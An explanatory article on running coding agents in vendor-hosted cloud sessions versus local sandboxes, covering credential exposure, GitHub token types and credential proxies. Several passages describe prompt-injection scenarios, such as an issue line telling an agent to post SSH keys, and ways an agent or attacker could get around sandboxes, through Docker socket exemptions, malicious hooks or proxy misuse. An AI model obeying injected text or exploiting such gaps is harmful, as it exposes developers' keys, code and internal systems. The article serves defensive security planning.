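# Running coding agents on vendor-hosted machines instead of hardening a local sandbox

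## How a coding agent runs on a vendor's machine

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work. A developer describes a bug or a feature, and the agent reads the project's files, edits them and runs commands until it finishes the job or the developer stops it. The agent can run on the developer's computer, inside a terminal or a code editor. It can also run on a machine that its vendor operates. Five products work this way: OpenAI's Codex cloud, Google's Jules, GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, Anthropic's Claude Code cloud sessions and Cursor's cloud agents. A single run on a vendor's machine is a cloud session (OpenAI's term is "cloud task"), and the computer that executes its commands is the session machine.

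Running a coding agent on a vendor's machine is convenient because a session continues after the developer closes the laptop, and several sessions can run at once. It also appeals for security reasons, since the model's commands run on a computer that doesn't hold the developer's keys, files and logins. The alternative is to keep the agent on the laptop and have the operating system restrict what it can do. Which option limits the damage from an attacker or an agent's mistake more depends on details that differ between vendors.

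### The agent loop and the developer's account

OpenAI's *Codex Manual* describes the agent as a loop. The program calls the model, carries out the action specified in the model's output (reading a file, editing one, or running a command), and calls the model again with the result. For a bug fix, the model's first output might be a search for a function's name. The program runs the search and sends back the matching lines. The next outputs might be an edit to one of those lines and then a command to run the test suite. If a test fails, the program includes the error message in the next call. The model ordinarily runs on the vendor's servers, wherever the loop runs. Moving to a cloud session therefore changes where commands run, but the code the agent reads is sent to the vendor in either case.

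An operating system controls what a program may open largely based on which user account started it. An agent that a developer launches from a terminal can therefore initially open everything the developer can, whether or not the task needs it.

An invented but fairly ordinary case gives a sense of how much that is. A developer's laptop holds:

- an SSH key, a file that logs its holder in to remote computers and code hosts, which reaches 40 repositories (a repository is a project's files together with the history of their changes);
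- an administrator's AWS profile, meaning saved credentials with full rights over the company's account at Amazon's cloud service;
- a local database with customer records;
- a VPN connection into the company's internal network.

The company keeps its code on GitHub and has installed the vendor's GitHub app on 12 repositories, which gives the vendor access to their code. The developer wants the agent to fix one issue in one of these repositories.

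Without restrictions, an agent on this laptop can read the key, call AWS, query the customer records and contact internal servers. It needs none of this access to make the fix. A badly written cleanup command would be enough to do damage, even without an attacker. Security engineers worry more about prompt injection, in which the agent reads text from another source and follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. The model receives the developer's request, the issue, the source files and the output of commands all as text, and nothing guarantees that it will obey only the request. A stranger could add a line to the issue asking whoever fixes it to post the contents of the SSH folder to a web address. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that prompt injection can lead Codex to fetch and follow untrusted instructions, and advises caution with network access and web search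 for that reason.

The usual safeguard on a laptop is a local sandbox, a set of operating-system restrictions on which files and network hosts the agent can reach. OpenAI builds one into the local version of Codex, using Seatbelt on macOS and `bwrap` and `seccomp` on Linux. By default, commands get no network access and can write only inside the active project folder, and Codex has to ask before going further. The file and network restrictions depend on each other. Anthropic argues, according to InfoQ (2025), that an agent with open network access could send out SSH keys, while an agent with open file access could break out of the sandbox and regain network access.

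The developer can also turn all of this off. Codex has a flag, `--yolo` for short, that runs it with no sandbox and no approvals, which OpenAI marks as not recommended. So local protection depends on having the right settings on the same computer that holds the 40-repository key and the customer records. A cloud session starts on a computer that has never held either.

That computer is either a virtual machine or a container. A virtual machine is a complete computer simulated in software, with its own operating system, and one physical server can host many. A container is a lighter alternative, a group of processes that has its own view of files and network but shares the operating system's core (the kernel) with whatever else runs on the host. How well either one separates customers from each other depends on the vendor's engineering, which the developer mostly cannot inspect.

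### One session from start to finish

The user must first give the vendor access to the code. Codex users connect a GitHub account, which lets Codex work with the code in their repositories and create pull requests, according to OpenAI's *Codex web*. Cursor asks for read and write privileges for its GitHub app on every repository the user wants to edit, according to its *Secrets & Network* page. Google's *FAQ* explains that Jules users choose its repositories in GitHub's settings. For Copilot, GitHub already hosts the code. On business and enterprise plans, an administrator turns the agent on and repository owners can opt out, according to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*.

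Each grant relies on a repository token, a credential that lets its holder read or change repositories. In the running case, the grant covers 12 repositories, although the task concerns only one. How much of that access a session can use depends on where the vendor keeps the token and how narrowly it limits the token's scope.

OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, an undated documentation page, divides a cloud task into five steps. The other vendors' sessions follow much the same order.

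1. **The machine and the code.** Codex creates a container and checks out the repository, which means that it puts the files in place as they stood at the branch or commit the user selected. (A commit is one saved change, and a branch is a separate line of commits.) The files normally come from GitHub and not from the laptop. Claude Code's `--cloud` command works the same way: the virtual machine clones, or copies, the GitHub version of the current branch, so the developer has to push local commits first, as Anthropic noted in its documentation as of 29 November 2026. There are exceptions. If the repository has no remote copy, or the Claude GitHub App is missing from it, Claude Code uploads a bundle of the local repository. A developer who delegates a task to Codex from a local machine also sends along the current working state, according to the OpenAI manual.

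2. **The setup script.** Codex runs a script that installs the libraries and tools the project depends on. This is the setup phase, before the model issues any commands. Copilot's counterpart is a file called `copilot-setup-steps.yml` in the repository. In GitHub's *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment*, the argument for writing one is that Copilot can find dependencies by trial and error, but slowly and unreliably, and may fail altogether on private ones. If one of these setup steps fails, Copilot skips the rest and starts work with whatever is there.

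3. **The network settings.** Codex applies the internet rules that the user chose for the agent phase, the period in which the model issues commands. Setup scripts have internet access, and the agent by default does not. Codex also removes configured secrets such as passwords before this phase begins. Other vendors draw these lines elsewhere; Cursor, for one, gives its agents internet access by default.

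4. **The work.** The agent runs terminal commands in the loop described above, edits code and tries to check its own changes. If the repository contains a file named `AGENTS.md`, Codex uses it to find the project's test commands.

5. **The result.** Codex shows its answer and a diff, a line-by-line list of what it changed. The user can ask for more work or open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the changes into the project that other people can review first.

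Step one doesn't always produce a new machine. Codex keeps a container's state for up to 12 hours after setup and reuses it for new tasks. OpenAI says that on business and enterprise plans, everyone with access to the environment shares that cache. When Codex resumes a container, it checks out the right branch and runs a shorter maintenance script instead of the full setup, if the user has supplied one. Cursor stores encrypted snapshots of the virtual machine's disk so later sessions can skip cloning and setup. Google says Jules gets a fresh virtual machine for every task. GitHub calls Copilot's environment ephemeral and saves time by preparing the image each environment starts from. GitHub announced in *Copilot cloud agent starts 20% faster with Actions custom images* (2026) that this change cut startup time by more than 20 percent, on top of a 50 percent improvement in March.

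Step four differs most from ordinary local use, because often nobody is watching. Cursor's cloud agents run all terminal commands automatically, whereas its desktop agent needs the user's approval for each one. Cursor says that running commands automatically lets the agent rerun tests until they pass, but that an attacker could use prompt injection to make it upload code to a malicious site. OpenAI said in *Introducing Codex* (2025) that a task typically takes between 1 and 30 minutes, and GitHub says that Copilot sessions stop at 59 minutes and cannot be extended. A person doesn't have to start each session. GitHub lets users set Copilot to run on a schedule or whenever someone opens an issue, and Anthropic lets users set Claude to monitor a pull request and push fixes when a test fails or a reviewer comments.

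In the running example, the session machine holds one repository, that project's dependencies and whatever the developer configured for the environment. None of the five steps uses the SSH key, the AWS profile, the customer database or the VPN connection unless the developer deliberately supplies it.

### The five systems

Vendors rename these products and change their status quickly. On 27 August 2025, GitHub (2025) extended its "Copilot coding agent", then in public preview, to more enterprise customers. By 23 April 2026, the agent was called Copilot cloud agent, and GitHub (2026) was adding a matching field to its usage reports. Anthropic launched its version as a research preview called Claude Code on the web. A later note on the launch post, Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* (2025), gives the current name, cloud sessions, and announces general availability.

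Google is shutting down Jules, its asynchronous coding agent. It first showed Jules in December 2024 and opened it to everyone in May 2025 (Korevec, 2025, *Build with Jules, your asynchronous coding agent*). Jules left beta on 6 August 2025, according to TechRepublic's *Google's Jules AI Coding Agent Now Generally Available*. Less than fifteen months later, Google announced the shutdown and said it would carry what it had learned into another product, Antigravity. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) relayed the statement on 30 October 2026 in *推出不到两年，谷歌关闭AI编程智能体Jules* (2026). Users have until 11 November 2027 to finish their sessions, after which existing projects become read-only, according to TechRadar's *Google kills off Jules, its AI coding agent*.

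| System | First public release | Name and status | Session machine, in the vendor's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (OpenAI) | 16 May 2025, research preview (OpenAI) | Codex cloud | Isolated container (OpenAI, undated) |
| Jules (Google) | 20 May 2025, public beta (Korevec) | Jules; winding down as of 30 October 2026 (凤凰网) | Google Cloud virtual machine (Korevec, May 2025) |
| Copilot coding agent (GitHub) | In public preview by 27 August 2025 (GitHub) | Copilot cloud agent by 23 April 2026 (GitHub) | Ephemeral environment powered by GitHub Actions (GitHub, undated) |
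| Claude Code on the web (Anthropic) | 20 October 2025, research preview (Anthropic) | Cloud sessions; generally available as of 23 September 2026 (Anthropic) | Cloud virtual machine (Anthropic, 29 November 2026) |
| Cursor | Not dated | Cloud agents (Cursor, undated) | Isolated virtual machine in Cursor's AWS infrastructure (Cursor, undated) |

The last column gives the vendors' own descriptions, which don't establish how strong the isolation is. For example, the word "container" in the first row doesn't rule out a virtual machine, because a vendor can run containers inside virtual machines. The price list in the OpenAI manual offers business customers "larger virtual machines to run cloud tasks faster".

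GitHub Actions, in the Copilot row, is GitHub's existing service for running automated jobs, such as builds and tests, on machines called runners. Copilot uses a standard Ubuntu Linux runner hosted by GitHub by default, but GitHub's documentation says customers can choose other runners, including ones they operate themselves. Anthropic likewise lets an organization route its sessions to a self-hosted environment. In that arrangement, the customer runs the session machine and the vendor still supplies the model and the control service, so the commands run on neither the laptop nor the vendor's computers.

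Some official pages are out of date. Microsoft's training unit *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* still lists self-hosted runners as unsupported, although GitHub now gives instructions for setting them up. Google still describes Jules as a public beta. A security team that relies on a particular setting should check it in the product.

### Remote control of a local session

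A product's name does not reliably indicate where its commands run. "Codex" covers both local and cloud threads. Copilot has a cloud agent and also an "agent mode" that, according to the GitHub overview, makes edits directly in the developer's local environment. Google is moving its effort from Jules to Antigravity, a desktop app meant to run locally, according to Engadget's *Google is ditching Firebase Studio soon*. In its wind-down statement, however, Google also promises background work in remote environments. A team that moves from Jules to Antigravity could end up running its agents on its own laptops again.

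A cloud session is most easily confused with Remote Control, an Anthropic feature that lets a developer follow and steer a session from a phone or a browser. On the phone it looks much like a cloud session, but the session runs on the developer's own computer, with access to whatever that computer allows it. The names of the command-line options add to the confusion. Anthropic explains that `--cloud` starts a cloud session, `--remote-control` exposes a local session to other devices, and the older `--remote` is a deprecated alias for `--cloud`, although it sounds like `--remote-control`.

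Developers can also move a cloud session to their own machine. Anthropic's `--teleport` command copies the session's conversation into the developer's terminal, and all further work in that copy happens locally. Suppose the developer in the running case lets a cloud session write the fix and then teleports it to the laptop for one last test. If the agent read a hostile instruction in the issue, that text may well be in the copied conversation. The agent is now running on the machine that has the SSH key, the AWS profile, the customer records and the VPN connection, and only the laptop's own sandbox and approval settings protect them.

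## What stays behind on the developer's computer

The laptop in the running case holds four valuable things, and most developers' machines hold more, such as package-registry tokens, other projects, a logged-in browser and a copy of Docker. According to the University of Vermont's early-release support article *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, Claude Code has no file restrictions by default, so the shell commands it runs can reach protected university data or authentication keys.

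Claude Code's local sandbox removes part of this exposure. As Anthropic documented it in October 2026, the sandbox is off until the developer turns it on. It then lets shell commands write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the developer has added, and its list of permitted network hosts starts empty. Commands can still read the entire computer except for certain denied directories, and the sandbox has no built-in list of credential files to deny.

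### The laptop's contents, item by item

The SSH key is normally in the `.ssh` folder in the developer's home directory. Any command the agent runs can open it, sandboxed or not, unless someone has configured the sandbox to block that folder. A passphrase on the key gives limited protection because many developers load the unlocked key into `ssh-agent`, a background program that handles logins for other programs on the same computer. An unsandboxed command can then use the key without knowing the passphrase. A session machine has neither the key file nor a connection to the laptop's `ssh-agent`. It gets the project's code through the vendor's access to GitHub.

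Cloud credentials are files too, and an agent can use them without reading them. Amazon's `aws` command loads the saved profile automatically, so an agent that runs `aws s3 ls` on the developer's computer gets a list of the company's storage. On a session machine built from a fresh clone, the same command fails because there is no saved profile. The agent can't log in through the company's single sign-on either, since in July 2026 Anthropic listed AWS SSO as unsupported because it needs a browser login that can't run in a cloud session.

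A package registry, such as npm for JavaScript, is a library from which developers install other people's code. A developer's access token for the registry usually sits in a file called `.npmrc` or in an environment variable, a named value that a terminal passes to every command it starts. If the token allows publishing, a thief can release a tampered version of a package that many computers will install. An example configuration from Anthropic hides the AWS credentials file, the SSH folder and the variables `GITHUB_TOKEN` and `NPM_TOKEN` from sandboxed commands, but someone has to write each of those four entries. A session machine takes its variables from the cloud environment's settings, so it doesn't receive the ones in the developer's terminal.

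On a developer's computer, other repositories are often in neighbouring folders. The local sandbox stops commands from changing them, but by default it lets commands read them. A session machine has only the repositories that the user selected.

It is less certain that a locally sandboxed agent could use the developer's browser logins. By default, sandboxed commands can read the browser's profile folder, which holds the session cookies that keep the user logged in. Browsers often encrypt these cookies with a key held by the operating system, so copying the file may not be enough. An agent can reach the logins more directly if the developer allows it. On macOS, a setting called `allowAppleEvents` lets sandboxed commands launch other applications and send instructions to running ones, subject to the system's consent prompt. Claude Code's computer-use feature operates apps on the developer's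 real desktop, with a prompt for each app. Any browser on a session machine starts with no logins.

Docker, a program that runs containers, takes its instructions through a socket, a special file that programs on the same computer use to exchange messages. A program with access to that socket can start a container with the laptop's whole disk attached, then read or change the files on it. Anthropic warns that giving sandboxed commands access to the socket effectively gives them access to the host system. The `docker` command doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and the documented fix is to exempt commands that match a pattern such as `docker compose *`. Exempted commands run with the developer's full access, normally after a permission prompt. Since `docker compose` takes its instructions from a file in the project folder, Claude can write that file and then run it outside the sandbox.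 As Anthropic described them in November 2026, cloud sessions have their own Docker, and a container there can attach at most the session machine's disk.

On every computer, `localhost` refers to that computer itself. Developers run databases and test servers there, often with a weak password or none, because other computers can't connect to them. An agent on the developer's laptop could connect, though Claude Code's sandbox blocks direct connections to these services by default. On macOS, the setting that allows them, `allowLocalBinding`, opens every port at once, so a developer who turns it on to let tests reach one server also exposes any customer database running there. In a cloud session, `localhost` refers to the session machine. Anthropic installs PostgreSQL and Redis (two common database programs) on it but leaves them switched off, and neither contains any of the laptop's data.

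Every program on the laptop can usually use the VPN connection, so internal wikis, build servers and staging systems can't distinguish the agent's connections from the developer's. The local sandbox normally requires the developer's approval before connecting to a new host, and once an internal hostname is approved, the agent can reach it. In `bypassPermissions` mode, which skips most approval prompts, sandboxed commands can also reach unlisted hosts unless a stricter network setting is on. A session machine is in a data centre with no connection to the VPN, so it can't reach the company's server at an internal address such as 10.0.0.5.

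### Blocking and never supplying

A local sandbox starts with access to everything the developer's account can open, then restricts that access. Where the default is open, as it is for reading files, somebody has to correctly identify and block each sensitive item, and anything they forget stays exposed. A fresh session machine starts with an operating system, some tools and a clone of the repository. The developer's SSH key is absent because nobody put it there, so nobody has to remember to block it.

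Configuration mistakes are also easier to notice in a cloud session. If the session lacks a token it needs, the installation fails and someone looks into it. A developer who forgets to block `.npmrc` in a local sandbox may not notice that the agent can read the token, because every build still works.

A carefully configured sandbox narrows the gap. Claude Code lets the developer block the whole home directory and reopen only the project, and a single setting, `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`, does much the same without a list of paths. *Restricting Claude Code's sandbox configuration*, a note from the software company makandra, describes a configuration that blocks the home directory and reopens selected paths. But that configuration also opens all Unix sockets to sandboxed commands and runs every `git` command outside the sandbox. On a laptop that runs Docker, those sockets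 can include Docker's, through which a command can reach the whole disk. There were presumably good reasons for each exception, since ordinary development work breaks without some of them.

The built-in sandbox also has gaps. It restricts only shell commands and the processes they start, and the University of Vermont says the most common mistake is assuming that it restricts everything. Claude Code's own file-reading tool follows separate permission rules, so an entry in the sandbox's `denyRead` list doesn't stop it. Hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments, have the developer's full access. So do local MCP servers, which are helper programs that give the agent extra tools. If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox. A developer can put everything behind one boundary by running the entire Claude Code process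 in a container or virtual machine on the laptop. This is close to building a session machine locally, and it has the same advantage as long as the developer doesn't connect the home directory to it.

### What travels with the repository

A cloud session can use the code and agent configuration that the developer has committed, but not what exists only on the laptop. Anthropic described most of the cases below in July 2026.

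| Committed to the repository: available in the session | Only on the developer's machine: left behind |
|---|---|
| The project's instructions in `CLAUDE.md` | Personal instructions in `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md` |
| Hooks in the project's `.claude/settings.json` | Hooks in user-level settings |
| MCP servers listed in `.mcp.json` | MCP servers that the developer added privately |
| The project's skills, agents and commands | Personal skills, agents and commands |
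| Plugins that the project's settings declare | Plugins enabled only in user settings |

Anthropic described two exceptions as of November 2026. On machines that Anthropic hosts, a session with several repositories doesn't load hooks from any of them. A cloud thread in a "project", Anthropic's way of grouping many sessions, loads only `CLAUDE.md` and general rule files from the repository.

Committed hooks matter for security because anyone who can change the repository can add one. On the laptop, a malicious hook would run outside the sandbox with access to the SSH key and the AWS profile. In a cloud session, the hook still runs and can tamper with the code or misuse whatever the user has supplied, but it can't reach the files and credentials left on the laptop.

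The developer's protections stay on the laptop too. A cloud session doesn't load user-level settings, so any command bans the developer set there don't apply unless the developer also commits them to the repository. Restrictions that a company installs on laptops through device-management software don't apply either. Anthropic's server-managed settings do apply to ordinary cloud sessions, because Claude Code fetches them when the session starts.

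Some things belong to the developer's account and can be available on any machine. As of July 2026, sessions automatically load skills that the user enabled on claude.ai. They can also use connectors, which link Claude to outside services. Anthropic says connector traffic goes through its servers, so it doesn't depend on the session's network allowlist. It advises users to turn off connectors they don't need. A connector to the company's document store could give a session access to files that were never on the laptop.

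Any secrets committed to the repository are copied to the vendor's machine along with the code. Google, in its FAQ for Jules as of July 2026, tells users not to commit API keys, tokens or credentials. Deleting a committed password from the current files isn't enough, because Git keeps earlier versions and an ordinary clone copies them. The reliable remedy is to cancel the credential and issue a new one. A local sandbox has the same weakness, because the agent must be able to read the project folder.

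### Uploading a repository from the laptop

When Claude Code uploads a bundle from the laptop instead of cloning from GitHub, the session can receive unpushed work. According to Anthropic, as of November 2026, Claude Code uploads a GitHub repository this way if it doesn't have the Claude GitHub App, even if the developer has already connected a GitHub login another way. Setting `CCR_FORCE_BUNDLE=1` forces an upload in other cases.

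For a full clone, the bundle includes uncommitted changes to tracked files (those Git already follows) and the history of all branches, even any the developer never pushed. A developer who kept a branch private because they had committed a production password to it could therefore send that password to the vendor. If the repository is 100 MB or larger, Claude Code falls back to the current branch alone and then to a single snapshot of the files without history. Untracked files stay behind unless the developer runs `git add` on them.

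On macOS, Linux and WSL (Linux running inside Windows), Claude Code leaves behind uncommitted changes to files whose names look like credentials or keys, such as `.env` files, Terraform's `*.tfvars` files, and private keys called `id_rsa` or ending in `.pem`. It also leaves behind edits to files under a Git filter, such as Git LFS, which handles large files. Claude Code shows the developer which files stayed on the machine, and the session gets the last committed version of each, if there is one.

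This filter doesn't exist on native Windows. Changes to tracked files upload as they are, whatever the file's name, and Anthropic tells users to stash or revert any edit they don't want to send. So if a developer has put a live database password into a tracked `.env` file, the password uploads from native Windows but not from a Mac.

Even where the filter exists, it protects only uncommitted changes, so a key committed last year is uploaded with the repository's history. The documented filter also matches files by name, so a password pasted into `config.yaml` would probably pass. Like a local deny list, it blocks only the names that somebody thought to include.

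If the vendor is Anthropic and the company allows cloud sessions, a developer who runs `claude --cloud` in a repository without the vendor's GitHub app uploads that repository as a bundle. The company therefore can't assume that the vendor can receive code only from the 12 repositories that have the app.

### Tunnels to private services

Cursor's *Cloud Environment Setup*, as of October 2026, recommends giving a cloud agent the same repositories, tools, secrets and network access that a developer would use. An agent that can't run tests or query services can't check its own work. But a team that follows this advice completely recreates the laptop's exposure on the vendor's machine. Cursor also warns that `.env.local` files can end up in a saved disk snapshot, where later sessions can read them.

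The agent needs a network path to reach private services, and Cursor documents several. With Cloudflare Tunnel, the company runs a small program called a connector inside its own network. The connector makes an outgoing connection to Cloudflare, so the company doesn't have to open its firewall to incoming traffic. To reach an internal web service, the agent sends a request with an access token to a normal web address, and Cloudflare passes the request through the connector. For a database, a second program on the session machine listens on `localhost` and forwards whatever it receives to the database, so the project's code can use the database as if it were on the same machine.

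With Tailscale, a VPN product, the session machine instead joins the company's private network and sends traffic through a local proxy. The agent can then reach whatever that network's access rules allow, which may be anything from one database to every internal server. For AWS environments, Cursor's *Governed Cloud Agents for private code and internal services* recommends AWS PrivateLink, which keeps the traffic off the public internet but doesn't limit what an agent can do to the service it connects to.

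A tunnel can even lead back to an employee's computer. Grok Bot, an xAI product, uses computers in Cursor's cloud, and xAI's *Connect to private networks* describes an option to route their traffic through a team member's desktop. An internal server would then receive the agent's traffic from that desktop, much as it would if the agent were running there.

Opening the company firewall to the vendor's internet addresses is a cruder method. Cursor publishes the address ranges its agents use, but as of September 2026 it advises against using them as the main security mechanism. The ranges belong to the service as a whole, so a rule based on them would probably admit other customers' agents too.

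Some companies place the session machine inside their own network instead. According to a reply in the Cursor forum thread *Cloud agents*, a self-hosted machine resolves internal names and reaches internal services directly, without a tunnel. This is convenient, but it changes the network default from closed to open. The machine still lacks the developer's SSH key, but it can contact every internal host that the company's network rules don't block, so someone again has to list what to block.

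### The laptop in the running case

Suppose the developer hands the issue to a cloud session that clones the repository from GitHub, and later finds that the fix needs the customer database. The session could reach the database through a tunnel, with a connector on the laptop that forwards only its port.

| On the laptop | Cloud session without extras | With a tunnel to the database port and a limited database account |
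|---|---|---|
| SSH key for 40 repositories | Out of reach | Out of reach |
| AWS administrator's profile | Out of reach | Out of reach |
| Customer database | Out of reach | Open to whatever the database account can read or change |
| VPN into the internal network | Out of reach | Out of reach |

The results in the first column hold unless the developer deliberately supplies one of these things or runs the returned code on the laptop. The session might still reach some of the company's other repositories through the vendor's GitHub access, which covers 12 repositories.

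The second column depends on the tunnel's access rules and the database account. A Tailscale connection with broad access rules could give the agent access to much of the internal network again, along with the database. PostgreSQL lets an administrator account start programs on the computer that hosts the database, in this case the laptop. On some macOS installations the database server runs under the developer's own user account, so a program started this way could open the SSH key and the AWS profile. Developers often use an administrator account for local databases because it saves trouble, but an agent using that account through a tunnel could entirely undo its separation from the laptop.

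Most bug fixes don't need real customer data. The developer can ask the agent to start PostgreSQL on the session machine and fill it with invented records. This keeps all four assets out of the agent's reach, and the developer can close the laptop while the agent works. If the bug appears only with real data, the developer can copy just the few relevant records and remove names and addresses, which exposes much less than a live connection.

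## Repository access tokens: who holds them and how far they reach

The developer's SSH key stays on the laptop during a cloud session, so the session uses a repository token held by the vendor to fetch private code from GitHub and send changes back. GitHub issues several kinds of token, which differ in how many repositories they open, what the holder can do there and how long they work. In the running example, a thief who steals the session's token could reach all 40 of the developer's repositories, the 12 on which the company installed the vendor's app, or only the one with the issue, depending on the kind of token.

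### The kinds of GitHub token

A vendor can register its product with GitHub as an OAuth app or a GitHub App. OAuth is a standard procedure in which the user logs in on GitHub's site and approves the vendor's request. GitHub then issues a token to the vendor, which never sees the user's password.

An OAuth app acts as the user who approved it and, according to GitHub, can access every repository that the user can access. Its permissions come in broad groups called scopes. An app that only needs to read private code has to request the `repo` scope, which also lets it change the code and the repository's settings.

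A GitHub App gives the customer more control. Someone with authority over the organization's account installs the app and chooses which repositories it can access, and its permissions can be limited to reading code. The vendor can then obtain two kinds of token. An installation access token lets the app act under its own name. A user access token lets it act for one person, but only in repositories that both the person and the app can access. In GitHub's example, the app can access repositories A and B and the user can access B and C, so the token works only for B.

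The developer can also create a personal access token in GitHub's settings and hand it over like a password. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* describes two types. A classic token covers every repository in the developer's organizations and personal account. A fine-grained token covers a single owner's repositories, and the developer can limit it to selected ones.

| Token | Repositories it opens | What sets its permissions | Lifetime |
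|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth app token | All that the user can access | The scopes the user approved | Until someone revokes it |
| User access token from a GitHub App | Those that both the user and the app can access; the vendor can narrow it to one | Whatever the user and the app are both allowed to do | 8 hours by default; a refresh token, valid for 6 months, gets a new one |
| Installation access token from a GitHub App | All those the app can access, or fewer if the vendor asks | The app's permissions, or fewer if the vendor asks | 1 hour |
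| Personal access token (classic) | All in the user's organizations and personal account | The scopes the user chose | The user decides; it can have no end date |
| Personal access token (fine-grained) | Selected repositories of one owner | The individual permissions the user chose | The user decides; it can have no end date |

An organization's owners can shorten some of these lifetimes, for example by setting a maximum for fine-grained personal tokens. GitHub also revokes OAuth app tokens and personal tokens that go unused for a year, according to its *Token expiration and revocation*, but a thief can prevent this by continuing to use a stolen token. The app's owner, here the vendor, can turn off the default eight-hour limit on user access tokens, although GitHub advises against it.

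An installation access token can give access to repositories that the developer who started the session can't reach. Suppose the company has installed the vendor's app on 12 repositories, and a contractor has access to 3 of them. A user access token for the contractor covers only those 3, but an installation access token covers all 12 unless the vendor requests fewer, because it doesn't depend on any one person's access. A vendor that uses installation tokens therefore has to check each user's access itself. According to Cursor's *Security overview*, as of September 2026, an agent can reach only the repositories that the person who started it could already reach.

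### Connecting GitHub and copying a local login

Cursor asks for two approvals. An administrator installs Cursor's app on the repositories the company chooses, and then each user connects a personal GitHub account. Administrators can also put sensitive repositories on a blocklist.

On 25 November 2026, Anthropic described two ways to connect to GitHub. In the first, the developer starts in the browser and approves access on GitHub's site. Sessions can then clone any public repository, but they can work in a private one only if the company has installed the Claude GitHub App on it. In the running case, the company's choice of 12 repositories therefore still applies.

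The second way uses `gh`, GitHub's command-line program. Many developers have already logged in to `gh`, which keeps a token on the laptop. When the developer runs `/web-setup` in Claude Code, Claude Code reads this token, asks for confirmation and sends the token to Anthropic. Anthropic stores it encrypted with the developer's Claude account, and cloud sessions use it until the developer removes it. Those sessions can run on any repository the token can access, whether or not the Claude GitHub App is installed there.

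This raises the vendor's access in the running case from 12 repositories to 40. If the developer logged in to `gh` through a browser, the token belongs to an OAuth app, so it has no fixed expiry date and covers everything the developer's account can open. Anthropic then holds a credential that reaches the same repositories as the SSH key and may also allow changes to their settings. If the developer had already connected GitHub in the browser, `/web-setup` gives a warning before replacing that connection.

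Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans prevent this by default, because the command stays hidden until an owner turns on a setting called Quick setup. Developers with individual plans don't need anyone's permission, so a company that wants to prevent this should also ask whether its staff use personal Claude accounts for work.

Disconnecting GitHub in the Claude account deletes the copied credentials that Anthropic's cloud sessions use, but the token still works on GitHub. A developer who suspects a leak also has to revoke it there. If the token came from a browser login, revoking it signs `gh` out on all of the developer's machines.

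### When the token is on the session machine

The simplest way to give a session access to code is to put a token on the session machine. A typical sequence is:

1. The vendor's control service asks GitHub for a new installation access token or takes out a user's stored token.
2. The service passes the token to the session machine, perhaps in an environment variable or as part of the repository's web address.
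3. Git, running on the session machine, connects to GitHub and presents the token as a password.
4. GitHub checks that the token covers the repository and sends the files.
5. The vendor deletes the token from the machine or leaves it there for the later push, which is the step that sends new commits to GitHub.

An attacker who controls the machine while the token is on it can copy the token and use it from another computer. The attacker can then open every repository the token covers, including ones unrelated to the task. Stopping the session doesn't end this access, because GitHub will accept the token until it expires or someone revokes it.

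A vendor can reduce this risk by deleting the token after cloning and supplying it again only for the push, so that the model's commands run while the token is absent. This works only if the deletion is complete. Git saves the repository's address in a settings file inside the project, so a token in the address stays on the disk until someone removes it, and a disk snapshot may preserve another copy. An attacker can also use the agent phase to start a program that keeps running and waits for the token to return.

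Even a one-hour token gives a thief plenty of time to take the code, because a script can clone 12 ordinary repositories in a few minutes. Short lifetimes are more useful against slower attacks, such as when an attacker waits until the weekend to push a malicious change.

A company may also be able to configure its code host to accept connections only from certain internet addresses, which makes a stolen token much less useful on the thief's own computer. Cursor supports this with a "git egress proxy", which sends all git traffic through a small set of fixed addresses. The proxy's documented purpose is to control the address that traffic comes from, so it would not by itself keep a token off the session machine.

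OpenAI has fixed a flaw in Codex that could expose users' GitHub tokens, according to SC Media's *OpenAI fixes Codex flaw that could lead to GitHub token theft*. Codex authenticates to GitHub with OAuth tokens, which SC Media describes as short-lived but with high permissions by default. The short lifetime suggests these are user access tokens from a GitHub App, since OAuth app tokens have no set expiry. If so, the choice of repositories for the app by the company using Codex limits what a stolen token can open.

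### When a proxy holds the token

Anthropic uses a credential proxy to keep the real token off the session machine. The design, which the company introduced in Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), works roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic keeps the developer's GitHub token on its own servers and gives the session machine a different, scoped credential. GitHub wouldn't accept this credential, but Anthropic's proxy does.
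2. When the agent fetches or pushes code, git sends the request and the scoped credential to the proxy.
3. The proxy verifies the credential and inspects the request, for example to see what a push would change.
4. If the request passes, the proxy swaps in the real token and forwards the request to GitHub.
5. GitHub applies the real token's permissions and the repository's own rules, and the answer comes back through the proxy.

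Requests to GitHub's API, the interface through which programs read issues or open pull requests, work in a similar way. If the developer hasn't supplied a token, the variables `GH_TOKEN` and `GITHUB_TOKEN` on the session machine contain only the text `proxy-injected`, as Anthropic documented on 22 November 2026. The proxy replaces this placeholder with the real credential after the request leaves the machine. An attacker who prints every environment variable therefore finds no credential that works on GitHub from another computer. Vendors can protect keys for other services the same way.

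The attacker can still misuse the proxy from inside the session, because the proxy can't distinguish the agent's requests from valid requests sent by malicious code on the same machine. The attacker could download the repository's entire history, push commits, or post comments and open pull requests with the developer's credentials. Anthropic's documented limits on API requests restrict which repositories they can reach and block GraphQL, one of GitHub's query interfaces, but don't include a list of permitted actions within a repository. The attacker might therefore be able to do anything else there that the real token allows, possibly including merging a pull request if the repository's rules don't require a review first.

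Cutting the session off from the internet doesn't prevent this, because GitHub traffic goes through the proxy whatever network level the user chooses. Otherwise the agent couldn't push and would have no way to return its work.

A session can also last much longer than the task. After a few minutes without activity, Anthropic pauses the virtual machine and saves its files. The developer's next message usually restores the same machine, so a script that an attacker altered may still be there days later. Archiving a session only hides it from the list, while deleting it permanently removes the session and its data. Deletion is the safer choice after anything suspicious, although it can't undo a push or recover code that has leaked.

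#### Putting a token back on the machine

Developers can accidentally defeat the proxy by setting `GH_TOKEN` in the environment's settings. The value then passes unchanged to the session machine, where any command can read it. Anyone else who uses the environment can read it too.

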